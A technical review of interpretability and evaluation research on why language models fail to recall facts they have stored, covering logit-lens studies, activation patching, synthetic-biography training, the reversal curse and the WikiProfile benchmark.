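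The edit repaired no failure with a positive excess in any model. This result is a useful check on the software, but it follows from the algebra and gives no evidence about why the original answer was wrong. The edit also comes after the normalization step, which limits the length of the state, so it can produce final states that the model would never reach by itself.

When Ruscio and Thompson applied the edit during generation and let the model continue, the full answer was correct in only 30% to 38% of the main models' failures. Like the first-token cue that Sok and colleagues used, the edit supplies only the start of the answer, and the model still has to generate the rest. This can go wrong partly because different names can share a first token. If "Canberra" begins with the token "Can", the model might go on to write "Cancún".

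They also had to restrict the model to tokens with a letter or digit at the first step, which might have helped on its own. In the Qwen3 models, this restriction alone produced correct full answers in 1.5% to 5.0% of failures, compared with 21% to 37% when they added the edit.

The first version of the study reported that raising the answer's support almost never worked in Qwen2.5-3B, and it divided models into those limited by weak answers and those limited by strong rivals. That version contained the double-normalization error described earlier, which distorted the scores most in Qwen2.5-3B. In the current version, the edit repairs 90.7% of that model's failures, and Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn the division. They also changed the prompts and the set of questions, so the normalization error may not explain the whole difference.

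### Readable answers were no easier to repair

Ruscio and Thompson found no sign that failures with a readable answer were easier to repair at the end, as would be expected if the model had almost printed that answer. The edit repaired 74% to 90% of these failures in the main models, depending on the model and decoder, compared with 83% to 92% of all failures.

They then paired each readable failure with an unreadable one that had a similar margin before the edit. With the logit lens as the decoder, the edit repaired readable failures less often than unreadable ones in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in five of the eight. These figures are provisional because the software matched records by question text and may have mismatched repeated questions. The Qwen3 runs didn't have this problem and showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8 to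 31 points, three of which were clearly different from zero.

The design of the edit may explain much of this difference. Readable answers tended to start with more support, so they needed a smaller push to reach the target. Suppose two failures both have a margin of −1.5, and each unit of push raises the margin by 0.5, as in the Canberra example. If one answer starts with a support of 1 and the target is 4.5, it gets a push of 3.5, which raises the margin to 0.25 and repairs the error. If the other starts at 2.5, it gets a push of only 2, which raises the margin to −0.5 and leaves "Sydney" ahead.

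So the comparison doesn't show that readable errors are harder to fix in general. Pushes of equal size would have been a fairer test. But the comparison does undermine the common interpretation that finding "Canberra" in a middle layer means the model nearly output it. The final margin also depends on the rival answer, which the readability test doesn't measure.

### The head start of common answers

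A token may have a high score on almost every prompt. To separate this general advantage from evidence about the question at hand, Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final states of all 500 questions and wrote each state as that average plus a deviation:

h = h̄ + Δh

margin = h̄ · [w(a) − w(b)] + Δh · [w(a) − w(b)]

The first term is the baseline margin and the second is specific to the question. In the running example, suppose the average state is (0, 2), which leaves a deviation of (1, 0). The average state gives Canberra 0 and Sydney 2, for a baseline margin of −2. The deviation gives Canberra 1 and Sydney 0.5, for a margin of +0.5. The question-specific margin favours Canberra but is too small to offset the baseline, so the total is again −1.5.

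The baseline scored the wrong token above the right one in 67% to 82% of failures in the main models, by an average of 1.1 to 2.0 logits, and in 75% to 85% of failures in the Qwen3 models. Tokens that are common in ordinary text tended to have higher baseline scores, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.57. The pattern held when Ruscio and Thompson averaged over failures only, or over unrelated Wikipedia passages.

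Some of this is a selection effect. The rival is by definition the wrong token with the highest score, and tokens that reach the top are likely to have a high baseline whether or not the baseline caused the error. Comparing these figures with the baselines of the runners-up to correct answers would better show how much the head start matters. The average state also comes from factual questions, so the baseline isn't a bias that the model has before any input.

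Token frequency alone seems to explain few errors. Ruscio and Thompson built a direction from the unembedding vectors, weighted by how common each token is, and removed the final state's component along it. This shifted the models towards rarer tokens and increased the right answer's margin. The increase was about 1.1 logits larger than with a random change in Qwen2.5-3B, and 0.3 larger in Mistral-7B. But the intervention put the right answer first in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for the random change. In the Qwen3 models, it did no better than the random change.

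Removing the advantage of common tokens therefore leaves most errors in place. "Sydney" may also score higher because the question activates a strong association between Australia and Sydney, which would appear in the second term of the margin.

### When another phrasing gets the answer right

The final edit supplies the answer from outside. To find where the model's own support comes from, Ruscio and Thompson looked for pairs of prompts where a model recalled a fact in one format but missed it in another. They kept the question's wording the same but varied the labels around it, such as "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:", and whether there was an instruction line. They found 18 to 45 such pairs in each main model and 60 in each Qwen3 model.

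Activations at the last token were copied from a successful run into the failed one. In the table, "donor" refers to the successful run, which used either the same question in another format or a different question that the model answered correctly.

| What was copied | Main models, same question | Main models, different question | Qwen3, same question | Qwen3, different question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
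| State entering the last quarter of the layers | 56–89% | 0–12% | 67–90% | 0–23% |
| Feed-forward outputs in the last quarter | 50–90% | 0–10% | 57–75% | 0–32% |
| Attention outputs in the last quarter | 24–64% | 0–36% | 32–57% | 15–23% |

Each percentage is the share of failures in which the correct first token ranked first. For the first two rows, the donor's question made a clear difference in nearly every model. For attention outputs, it did so in only two of the eight main models and two of the five Qwen3 models. Copying outputs from a middle band of layers also repaired 39% to 74% of errors in the main models.

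Most of these failures could therefore be corrected without changing the last quarter of the network. Given a better state from earlier layers, the same late layers ranked the right answer first, which suggests that support for it was already too weak when it reached them. But as with run B in the earlier diagnosis, a strong enough input can also outweigh a fault in the late layers.

The facts in these pairs may be unusual. A model that loses an answer when "Question:" becomes "Q:" probably already had a narrow margin, and the test excludes the many errors that persist in every format. The donors for different questions also weren't matched by relation, so they can't fully separate support for Canberra from support for capitals in general. The results for the main models have the same record-matching problem as the paired comparison, but the Qwen3 results don't.

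### Evidence that late layers suppress the answer

Late suppression is a more specific claim than readability. It means that the right answer ranks first at some intermediate layer and later layers push it below a wrong one.

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, looked for this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2. They wrote several prompts for each fact in a large set and kept facts that the model got right with one prompt and wrong with another. They then used the logit lens at the end of the prompt to track the right answer's first token layer by layer.

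For each relation, Jiang and colleagues found the layer at which the right token most often ranked first. Averaged over relations, this peak rate was 31.3% in failed runs and 77.6% in successful ones. So at any one layer, the right token did not rank first in most failed runs, and they conclude that the model usually fails to extract the fact at all. In a minority of cases, the right token rose in rank in the middle of the network and then fell.

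The share of failed runs that had the right answer in first place at the peak layer may be larger than 31.3%. The lens missed 22.4% of the answers that the model later gave correctly, so it probably missed some in the failed runs too. If it was equally sensitive in failed and correct runs, the true share is about 40%.

But when Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 of the failures by hand, only just over half named a wrong entity. The rest were irrelevant or expressed uncertainty. Asked for the professional field of the mathematician Isaac Barrow, the model wrote that it was "not clear from the provided biographical information". The model starts a different kind of sentence in such a reply, so we can't tell from the low rank of "mathematics" in the middle layers how it would have compared with another field.

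Right and wrong outputs also emerged at different layers. Correct answers typically rose sharply around layer 20 of 32. Wrong outputs appeared much earlier with the tuned lens, often before layer 20, but only in the last two layers with the logit lens. Jiang and colleagues interpret the early signal as the model's guess before it has finished processing the question. However, the tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, so the signal may instead be the lens's own prediction based on the form of the prompt.

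A simple classifier trained on these layer-by-layer curves distinguished correct from incorrect outputs with 88% accuracy for this model, and 82% to 88% across the four models tested. It needs only the curve of the token the model produced, so it can flag a suspect answer without the correct one for comparison, but it doesn't show which stage failed.

In the failed runs, late feed-forward layers lowered the right token's score and raised the wrong one's. McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers normally lower the top answer's score even when the model is right, so the right token's lower score is not clear evidence of suppression. In the transfers between prompt formats, late feed-forward outputs from successful runs helped the right answer. These layers may support "Canberra" or "Sydney" depending on the state they receive.

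DoLa, the layer-contrasting method that Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is based on the idea that late layers contribute factual knowledge, so it favours tokens whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last one. Suppose the probability of the correct answer, Canberra, rises from 0.05 to 0.20 while that of Sydney rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Ordinary decoding outputs "Sydney", but DoLa favours "Canberra" because its probability has quadrupled. If late layers had instead cut Canberra from 0.40 to 0.20 and raised Sydney from 0.20 to 0.50, DoLa would favour the wrong answer even more strongly than ordinary decoding does. Late suppression of the correct answer would therefore need the opposite correction. The mixed results that Yu and colleagues obtained with DoLa suggest that neither pattern accounts for all factual errors.

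### Suppression in counting tasks

Two 2026 studies report clearer cases of suppression, but in counting tasks, where the model has to compute the answer from the prompt rather than recall a stored fact.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8. Linear probes recovered the list's true length from every layer after the embeddings, with an R² above 0.99. In a logit-lens analysis, the feed-forward network in layer 14 changed the leading number from 12 to 8.

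This doesn't look like the erasure of a correct answer, since the leading number before the change was 12, not the correct 10. Removing the feed-forward output also left the model's answer at 8. The probe's prompts differed only in the length of the list, so the probe may have picked up prompt length rather than a count the model could use.

The 3-billion-parameter version fits the claim better. Its leading number was 10 until a feed-forward network near the end changed it to 14. Replacing that network's output with its average on other lists gave the right answer for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words, but not for 10, 12 or 15, so even in this model the late layer seems to have been only part of the fault. Venkatesh ran the internal analysis on one prompt per condition.

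In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) had models count letters within words. The correct count was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than guessing. Probes tested on new words could still read the count at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, but they were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Some of the information therefore seems to get lost between the two positions, as in a selection failure.

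They then used the logit lens to measure how far the probability of the printed answer exceeded that of the correct one. In wrong answers, the final layer widened this gap by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B, which almost always outputs "1", and by about 7 points in Llama-3.2-3B. But these samples include only errors, and the printed answer is by definition the one that ends up most probable. Some widening in the last layer is therefore expected even if that layer only sharpens an existing preference.

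Prompts that already contain a wrong answer need similar care. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) appended either a correct or an incorrect token to factual questions and used the logit lens at that position to compare the two tokens' probabilities. In three of the models, the incorrect token reached about 11.5 times the probability of the correct one in the late layers. As Marín points out, the model may be conforming to the token it was given, and only a control with random tokens could distinguish this from rejecting the right answer.

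### Evidence that late layers rescue the answer

Late layers can also turn a wrong preference into a right one. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ in a detail that reverses the answer, such as a negation. At each layer, Deng measured the margin between the two possible answers in both prompts and subtracted one margin from the other. This cancels any general preference for one of the words, much as removing the baseline margin does. In many cases, the difference favored the wrong answer in the middle layers and the right one by the final layer.

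To test whether the last layers were responsible, Deng removed what the final 15% of layers add to the state. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still answered 95% of the negation items correctly, down from 98%. The new errors came mostly from items where the model had strongly preferred the wrong answer in its middle layers. The model's answer changed on 11% of items in the third with the strongest wrong preference, and on none in the third with the weakest. On a second task, which asks who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. The last layers therefore corrected some answers, but most answers didn't depend on them.

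These tasks don't involve stored facts either. The closest evidence on factual recall comes from Massoli and colleagues' small looped transformers, which answered far fewer questions correctly when they stopped at the first confident prediction than when they ran to the end. The later computation in those models was still retrieving the fact.

Deng's study also gives a reason to distrust apparent reversals. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, the logit lens showed a wrong preference of 0.72. When Deng copied the same states into a neutral prompt and ran the model from there, the measured preference was only 0.023. If the lens can exaggerate a wrong preference that later disappears, it can presumably do the same for a right one, and the disappearance would look like late suppression.

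Based on figures from Jiang and colleagues, bypassing Llama-2's late layers and taking the answer from the best single intermediate layer for each relation would correct at most 31% of the wrong first tokens and make at least 22% of the right ones wrong. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the model was right to begin with, and in practice one would have to choose the layer without knowing the answers.

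## How training makes a stored fact recallable

A model can recite a document word for word and still be unable to answer a simple question about it. Decoders and patches can show that a lookup fails in a trained model, but not why the weights return a fact for one wording and not for another. That depends largely on the text from which the model learned the fact.

### Memorized biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with invented biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, in that order. The first sentence might give Anya Briar Forger's birth date as October 2, 1996, and the fifth might give her employer as Meta Platforms. Only the first sentence included the person's name.

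They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on these texts until it predicted the start of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The training data included those people's biographies but no questions about them.

When trained on one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, the model answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of its correct answers were birth dates, which came straight after the name in each biography, and it got 33% of the birth date questions right. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed on the test questions, even though it memorized the answers in its fine-tuning data almost perfectly.

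When each person had five biographies, worded differently and with the sentences in random order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training also raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with a single biography per person.

### Where in the text a value becomes decodable

To find out what the varied text had changed, Allen-Zhu and Li ran two probing experiments. The first follows the model through a biography:

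1. The trained model reads a biography with its layers frozen.
2. The researchers record the final-layer hidden state at six positions, each just before one of the attributes.
3. At each position, they train a linear classifier to predict each of the six attributes, along with a small adjustment to the embedding table.

They trained the classifiers on half of the people, so memorizing those answers wouldn't help with the other half. The table shows how often the classifiers could decode the first token of the birth city at the earliest position, before the model had read any attribute. Always guessing the most common city would score 2.5%.

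| Training text for each person | Test questions answered correctly | Birth city decodable before the first attribute |
|---|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | 9.7% | 5.9% |
| One biography, shuffled once | 4.4% | 19.2% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% | 58.0% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% | 44.6% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% | 100% |

In a sixth of the shuffled biographies, the birth city comes first, so the model is about to write it anyway. This probably explains most of the 19.2% in the second row.

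The effect of sentence order is clearer for the employer. With one biography in a fixed order, the classifier recovered the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. Five wordings in the same order raised accuracy at the earliest position only to 5.5%, but five random orders of the same sentences raised it to 97%.

A fixed order lets the model predict the employer without relying on the name. By the time it reaches the employer sentence, it has read the name, birth date, birth city, university and major. There are 13.4 million combinations of birth date and birth city, so these two nearly always identify one of the 100,000 people. Training rewards a correct prediction whichever clues the model uses, so the model can learn that someone born on that date in that city works for Meta, without linking Meta to the name.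 Shuffling the sentences makes those clues unreliable, because the employer sometimes comes first.

In the second probing experiment, the model reads only a full name, without the biography, between a start token and an end token. A linear classifier then predicts each attribute from the final-layer state at the end token. Across the training sets, the classifier's accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on the test questions.

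These errors are best described as lookup failures. The weights store the employer under a key that includes the preceding text, which a bare question doesn't supply. Both probes used only the final layer, so they could have missed a value in the middle layers, and neither was tested on the failed question. But the same probes worked on models trained with varied text, and fine-tuning all the weights didn't extract the missing values either.

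Varied text about some people can make facts about others recallable. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people to the training data, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Probing showed that their attributes were now more directly linked to their names. The model had apparently learned from the people with varied biographies to store attributes with a name, and then did the same for everyone. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect.

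### Learning to handle a request

The biographies don't show whether a model that fails on a new wording has learned the fact less well. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated learning a fact from learning to retrieve it, using fictional capitals and Pythia-410M, a small pretrained model. They first trained one copy of the model on 1,000 capitals in five forms, including statements, questions and entries such as "Capital of A: B", and another copy on the same capitals written only as statements. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

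Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. Given "- Capital of X:", a form neither was trained on, the first copy answered 97.7% correctly and the second 0.0%. Training four times as long on the new capitals didn't help the second copy. First-stage practice helped even when the capitals were wrong or the facts were about currencies, so it had taught the model to handle a kind of request. But this didn't carry over to every wording, and the first copy answered only 16.5% correctly when given "X's capital is".

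The researchers then patched the failing copy by leaving the request unchanged and replacing the hidden state at its last token, in layer 4, with the state from a request that worked. Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. It still reached 95.1% when the replacement came from a question about a different country, which couldn't have supplied the right capital. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect.

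This looks more like a selection failure than a lookup failure, because the country's own state was good enough and the answer position only needed a better query. At layer 4, however, much of the patch's effect comes from replacing the final colon with "is". Making that change in the request itself, without the patch, gave 94.8%.

The two studies therefore locate the fault at different stages, although both models can produce the fact from its training sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li's model hadn't linked the value to the name, while Jang and colleagues' model probably had but couldn't use the link after a colon.

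### The reversal curse

A model can also learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters on statements about fictitious celebrities. Some statements put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each set had 30 facts, each in 30 wordings that kept the same order.

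| Order in training | Accuracy when the question has the same order | Accuracy when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The training data also included other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, to show the model that such statements are reversible. This didn't help, and neither did using larger datasets or other models, including Llama-1. Yet models easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt.

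Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability the model gave the correct name with that of a random name from the training data, and found no detectable difference. If the model had retrieved the correct name and narrowly failed to output it, that name should have been at least somewhat more probable than the random one. This suggests that the failure occurs before the readout, although it doesn't rule out a trace of the name in the hidden states that never affects the scores.

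In a test with real facts, GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name Cruise as her son. This comparison is harder to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order GPT-4's training data stated each fact, and its privacy training may discourage answers about obscure people. Llama-1 models without privacy training showed the same asymmetry.

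### No reverse link, or one the model can't use

The linear memory described earlier shows how a reverse link could be missing. Storing the fact that a leads to b adds the matrix baᵀ. If a and b have length 1 and are perpendicular, then

(baᵀ)a = b, but (baᵀ)b = (a · b)b = 0

To get from b back to a, the memory needs a second term, abᵀ, and learning the forward fact doesn't add it.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer with fixed attention and simplified embeddings. After training on forward facts alone, the model gives the right answer to a reverse question exactly the same score as every other candidate of its type. The tie disappears if the training data also include statements that map each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These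 add no information about who married whom, but they change which weights gradient descent reaches. In a pretrained model with a billion parameters, adding such statements raised success on reverse questions from near zero to as much as 50%. Some of the statements, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", come fairly close to stating the reverse relation.

The rival view is that the model has learned something about the pair but can't retrieve it when asked in the reverse direction. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that a transformer represents an entity differently when it reads the name and when it predicts it. If so, what the model learned about Uriah Hawthorne as an answer would not be linked to its representation of Uriah Hawthorne as the subject of a question. In support, the paper reports that transformers can learn reversal when their inputs represent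 abstract concepts instead of names.

If models lacked only access to a stored fact, practice on other facts should help, as it did with the new request forms in Jang and colleagues' study. Such practice did not help Berglund and colleagues' models. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) gave models much more of it in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. One of their datasets had 39,800 training sequences, which taught both directions of nearly every fact and left out the reverse direction of only 200. Models trained on it with ordinary next-token prediction still scored near 0% on those 200 reversals.

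Training the model to restore hidden words did succeed, with up to 100% accuracy on this dataset and 45% to 86% on Berglund and colleagues' celebrity data. But the model had to practise predicting the entity that answers a reverse question. When that entity was never hidden during training, accuracy fell to 0% in every dataset where the researchers could run this test.

Even the successful models seemed to store separate entries for the forward and reverse directions. The state that produced the forward answer was far from the state that produced the reverse answer, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other that distinguished a reversal from a move to some other fact. The two states could still be connected nonlinearly.

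For ordinary next-token training, a missing link is therefore the better-supported explanation, but this may not hold for other kinds of training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) argues that when a model generates text by filling in masked words, learning a forward statement can also store evidence that a reverse query can use.

More data doesn't automatically remove the reversal curse, because many facts are rare and may appear in only one direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that it persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They address it by training on each text a second time with its words in reverse order, keeping names intact.

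### Attention learns the route first

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how recall developed in an 8-layer model trained on similar synthetic biographies. They always tested the model's recall of a person's details with wordings it hadn't seen for that person, so reciting a training sentence wasn't enough.

The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned how common each attribute value was, which let it guess a plausible birthplace. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the best level possible without knowing anything about individuals. It learned who was born where only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. A larger population also delayed recall in the looped transformers, but to a greater depth rather than to a later point in training.

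To see what was changing during the plateau, the researchers saved one model's attention patterns at several stages of training. They then trained a new model, replacing its attention patterns with the saved ones. The new model learned faster when given patterns from late in the plateau, and had no plateau when given patterns from after it.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute this to how errors propagate backwards during training. Until the answer position attends to the person's name, the correction for a wrong birthplace goes mostly to irrelevant tokens, and the feed-forward layers that act on the name learn little. So the route for reading out a fact largely forms before the facts themselves are stored. The same route can also serve people who appear later in training, which may partly explain why training the model on well-documented people in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment helped it recall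 facts about the others.

As soon as the model learned facts about the people in its training data, it also began to give overconfident answers about people not in that data. The weights hold no answer for those people, so neither a better query nor a better readout would help.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models learn to recall facts and to recognize correct ones at different points in training, in a consistent order across model families and sizes.

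### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can add facts, as it did in Jang and colleagues' experiment, where the capitals were fictional and so the pretrained model can't have known them. Fine-tuning can also change access to facts without adding them, as their first training stage did. In another experiment, they kept the training sentences the same but shifted the model's state before the answer towards its state for a request ending in a colon. When they then tested the model without shifting its state, accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after normal training and 10.0% after training with random shifts.

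The two effects are harder to separate when a model may have already partly learned the facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned models to match medical terms to their identifiers. The models learned a pair faster when the pretrained model already weakly associated the term with its identifier, which suggests that fine-tuning sometimes strengthens an existing link instead of creating one.

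Training a model on new facts can also damage its recall of old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, it lost much of what it knew about the original people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a small feed-forward network with no attention reproduced the effect. This suggests that fine-tuning damaged the stored facts rather than the attention used to retrieve them. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

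*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) likewise treats the errors that follow fine-tuning as forgetting. It scores three groups of facts separately to distinguish effects that a single accuracy figure would combine. Accuracy on known facts in the training data measures adaptation to the task, accuracy on unknown facts measures new learning, and accuracy on known facts left out of training measures forgetting.

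### Evidence from pretrained models

The reversal curse has the best support in large models, since it appeared in GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and, less clearly, in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. The evidence for Zucchet and colleagues' learning phases comes entirely from synthetic biographies. Jang and colleagues used pretrained models, but none had more than 1.5 billion parameters. The failure was also milder in one of the newer models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already answered 60.3% of the list requests that Pythia-410M always missed.

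Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments used small models trained from scratch. They later found similar results with a billion parameters and data on 20 million people. They also report that a group led by Zhengbao Jiang confirmed their findings in a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama model. These results don't show how many of a large model's errors about real facts arise this way.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested a related idea with real facts in eleven pretrained models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. They replaced each answer in a relation with an arbitrary label. For the continent relation, for example, the label was "crab" for every European place and "zebra" for every Asian place. They fine-tuned each model on the labels for some places, without explaining the rule, and tested it on others. A model that had learned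 "crab" for Paris should also give "crab" for Munich, but only if it could use what it already knew about continents.

Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze trained a linear probe to read the original answer from the state at the subject's last token. Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy strongly predicted how well the new labels carried over, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the model. The model's accuracy on the original question was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. So a model can recall a fact and still be unable to use it to apply the new labels. They also translated each wrong label back into the original answer it stood for, then attributed the error to whichever of five explanations predicted that answer, dividing it equally when several did. The probe's top three answers for the subject accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8%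 when they shuffled the wrong answers. The pretrained model's own top three answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that fine-tuning can use information that is linearly decodable at the name. But Mehri and Schütze measured learning of a new relation rather than recall of the old one. They also didn't control the models' training text, so their correlations can't show whether varied text made some real facts easier to decode.

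## Tests of whole models from the outside

OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, so outside researchers can't decode the hidden state at "Australia" or patch the one at the colon. They can only change the prompt and compare the answers. If a model answers "Sydney" to one prompt and "Canberra" to another that doesn't give the answer away, its weights presumably hold the fact. But the two prompts lead to different forward passes, so the correct answer doesn't show where the failed pass went wrong.

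Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separate wrong answers into HK− errors, where the model's parameters don't hold the right answer, and HK+ errors, where the model answers wrongly despite having the knowledge it needs. They found HK+ errors across models and datasets, but models err on different examples, so researchers have to sort the errors separately for each model. The HK+ label concerns only what the weights hold, so the error could be a failure of lookup, selection or output.

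### Stored and known facts in WikiProfile

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile to distinguish encoding errors from readout errors in models whose weights are closed. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. They tested 13 models with and without reasoning (text a model generates before its answer) and sampled eight answers to every question. Another language model graded the answers, which totaled about 4.5 million.

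One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. Two tasks test whether a model has stored it. In one, the model receives the start of the Wikipedia article, up to Paterson's name, and has to continue the sentence. In the other, a question about the bassist replaces the unfinished sentence. The passages average about 100 words. The model has to respond without reasoning, so it can't work out the answer from other facts.

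Four more questions test whether the model can recall the fact without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, one in the article's wording and one in everyday language. The other two name Paterson and ask for the band. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

A question's grade is the share of right answers among those that the grader marked as clearly right or wrong:

g(q) = right / (right + wrong)

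A fact counts as stored if the grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks. It counts as known if the grade exceeds 0.5 on all four questions without the passage. The table gives the results for seven of the models, as shares of all facts.

| Model | Stored | Known without reasoning | Stored but not known without reasoning | Stored but not known even with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
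| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 25.8% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 33.7% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 35.5% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 29.9% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 40.2% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.8% | 40.2% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 13.5% | 13.0% |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% directly, and 11% to 12% even with reasoning. The paper's introduction gives 25% to 33% for direct recall failures, but its detailed results support the higher range. Larger Gemma 3 models stored far more facts, but the share they stored but could not recall also grew. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall now limits the strongest models more than storage does, at least for facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data.

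Any of the three failures could produce this pattern. A lookup failure is plausible because the passage gives the model a much richer key than the bare question does. Allen-Zhu and Li's model, trained on one biography per person, would pass the first passage task and fail the questions. WikiProfile would class that model's facts as stored but not recalled, yet even fine-tuning could not extract them, so "stored" here doesn't imply that a better question would retrieve the fact.

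### How the definitions widen the gap

A fact needs one success in two attempts to count as stored, and four successes in four to count as known. These rules produce a gap even if the passage makes no difference. Suppose a model passes every task with a probability of 0.9, independently. Then

stored: 1 − 0.1² = 99%

known: 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

This is close to GPT-5's actual result, although every task in the example is equally hard.

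The example exaggerates the effect, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others. GPT-5's results give a better idea of the effect's size. Among the facts it had stored, the model passed both questions in the article's direction for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for only about 65%. Requiring both directions therefore raises the share of stored facts that count as not recalled from about 17% to about 35%. The 17% is the fairer figure to compare with the passage tasks, because the questions in the article's direction have the same answers as those tasks.

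Calderon and colleagues defend the difference between the two rules. They argue that one success is enough to show that the weights hold a fact, while knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. That is a reasonable definition of robust knowledge, but it means that the 26% to 34% isn't the rate at which these models fail an ordinary question about a stored fact.

They also checked several of their choices:

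- With five other cutoffs in place of 0.5, the strongest models still stored nearly all the facts, even at 0.99, and more than 10% of facts still required reasoning.
- A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers.
- Resampling showed that eight answers per question fix the share of passed questions to within about half a percentage point.
- In 104 comparisons between the article's wording and everyday wording, none showed a significant difference.

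The last check partly answers the objection, since it suggests everyday wording isn't harder. But two wordings can have the same success rate and still fail on different facts, and a single failure is enough under the rule for known facts.

The passage might also let a model guess a fact that it never stored. The passage about Love and Money, for example, gives the band's city, its year of formation and the names of the other members. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to filter out guessable answers, and Gemma 3 1B passed a passage task for only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can seldom guess the answer from the passage. A stronger model can infer more from the same clues. Calderon and colleagues don't report the direct control, which would be to run the passage tasks on facts too recent for the model to have seen, where any success has to come from guessing.

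### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, the 20% from the least-visited Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, the 20% from the most-visited. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Among the stored facts, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. They conclude that rare facts are mostly stored but hard to recall, whereas earlier work had tended to treat them as missing.

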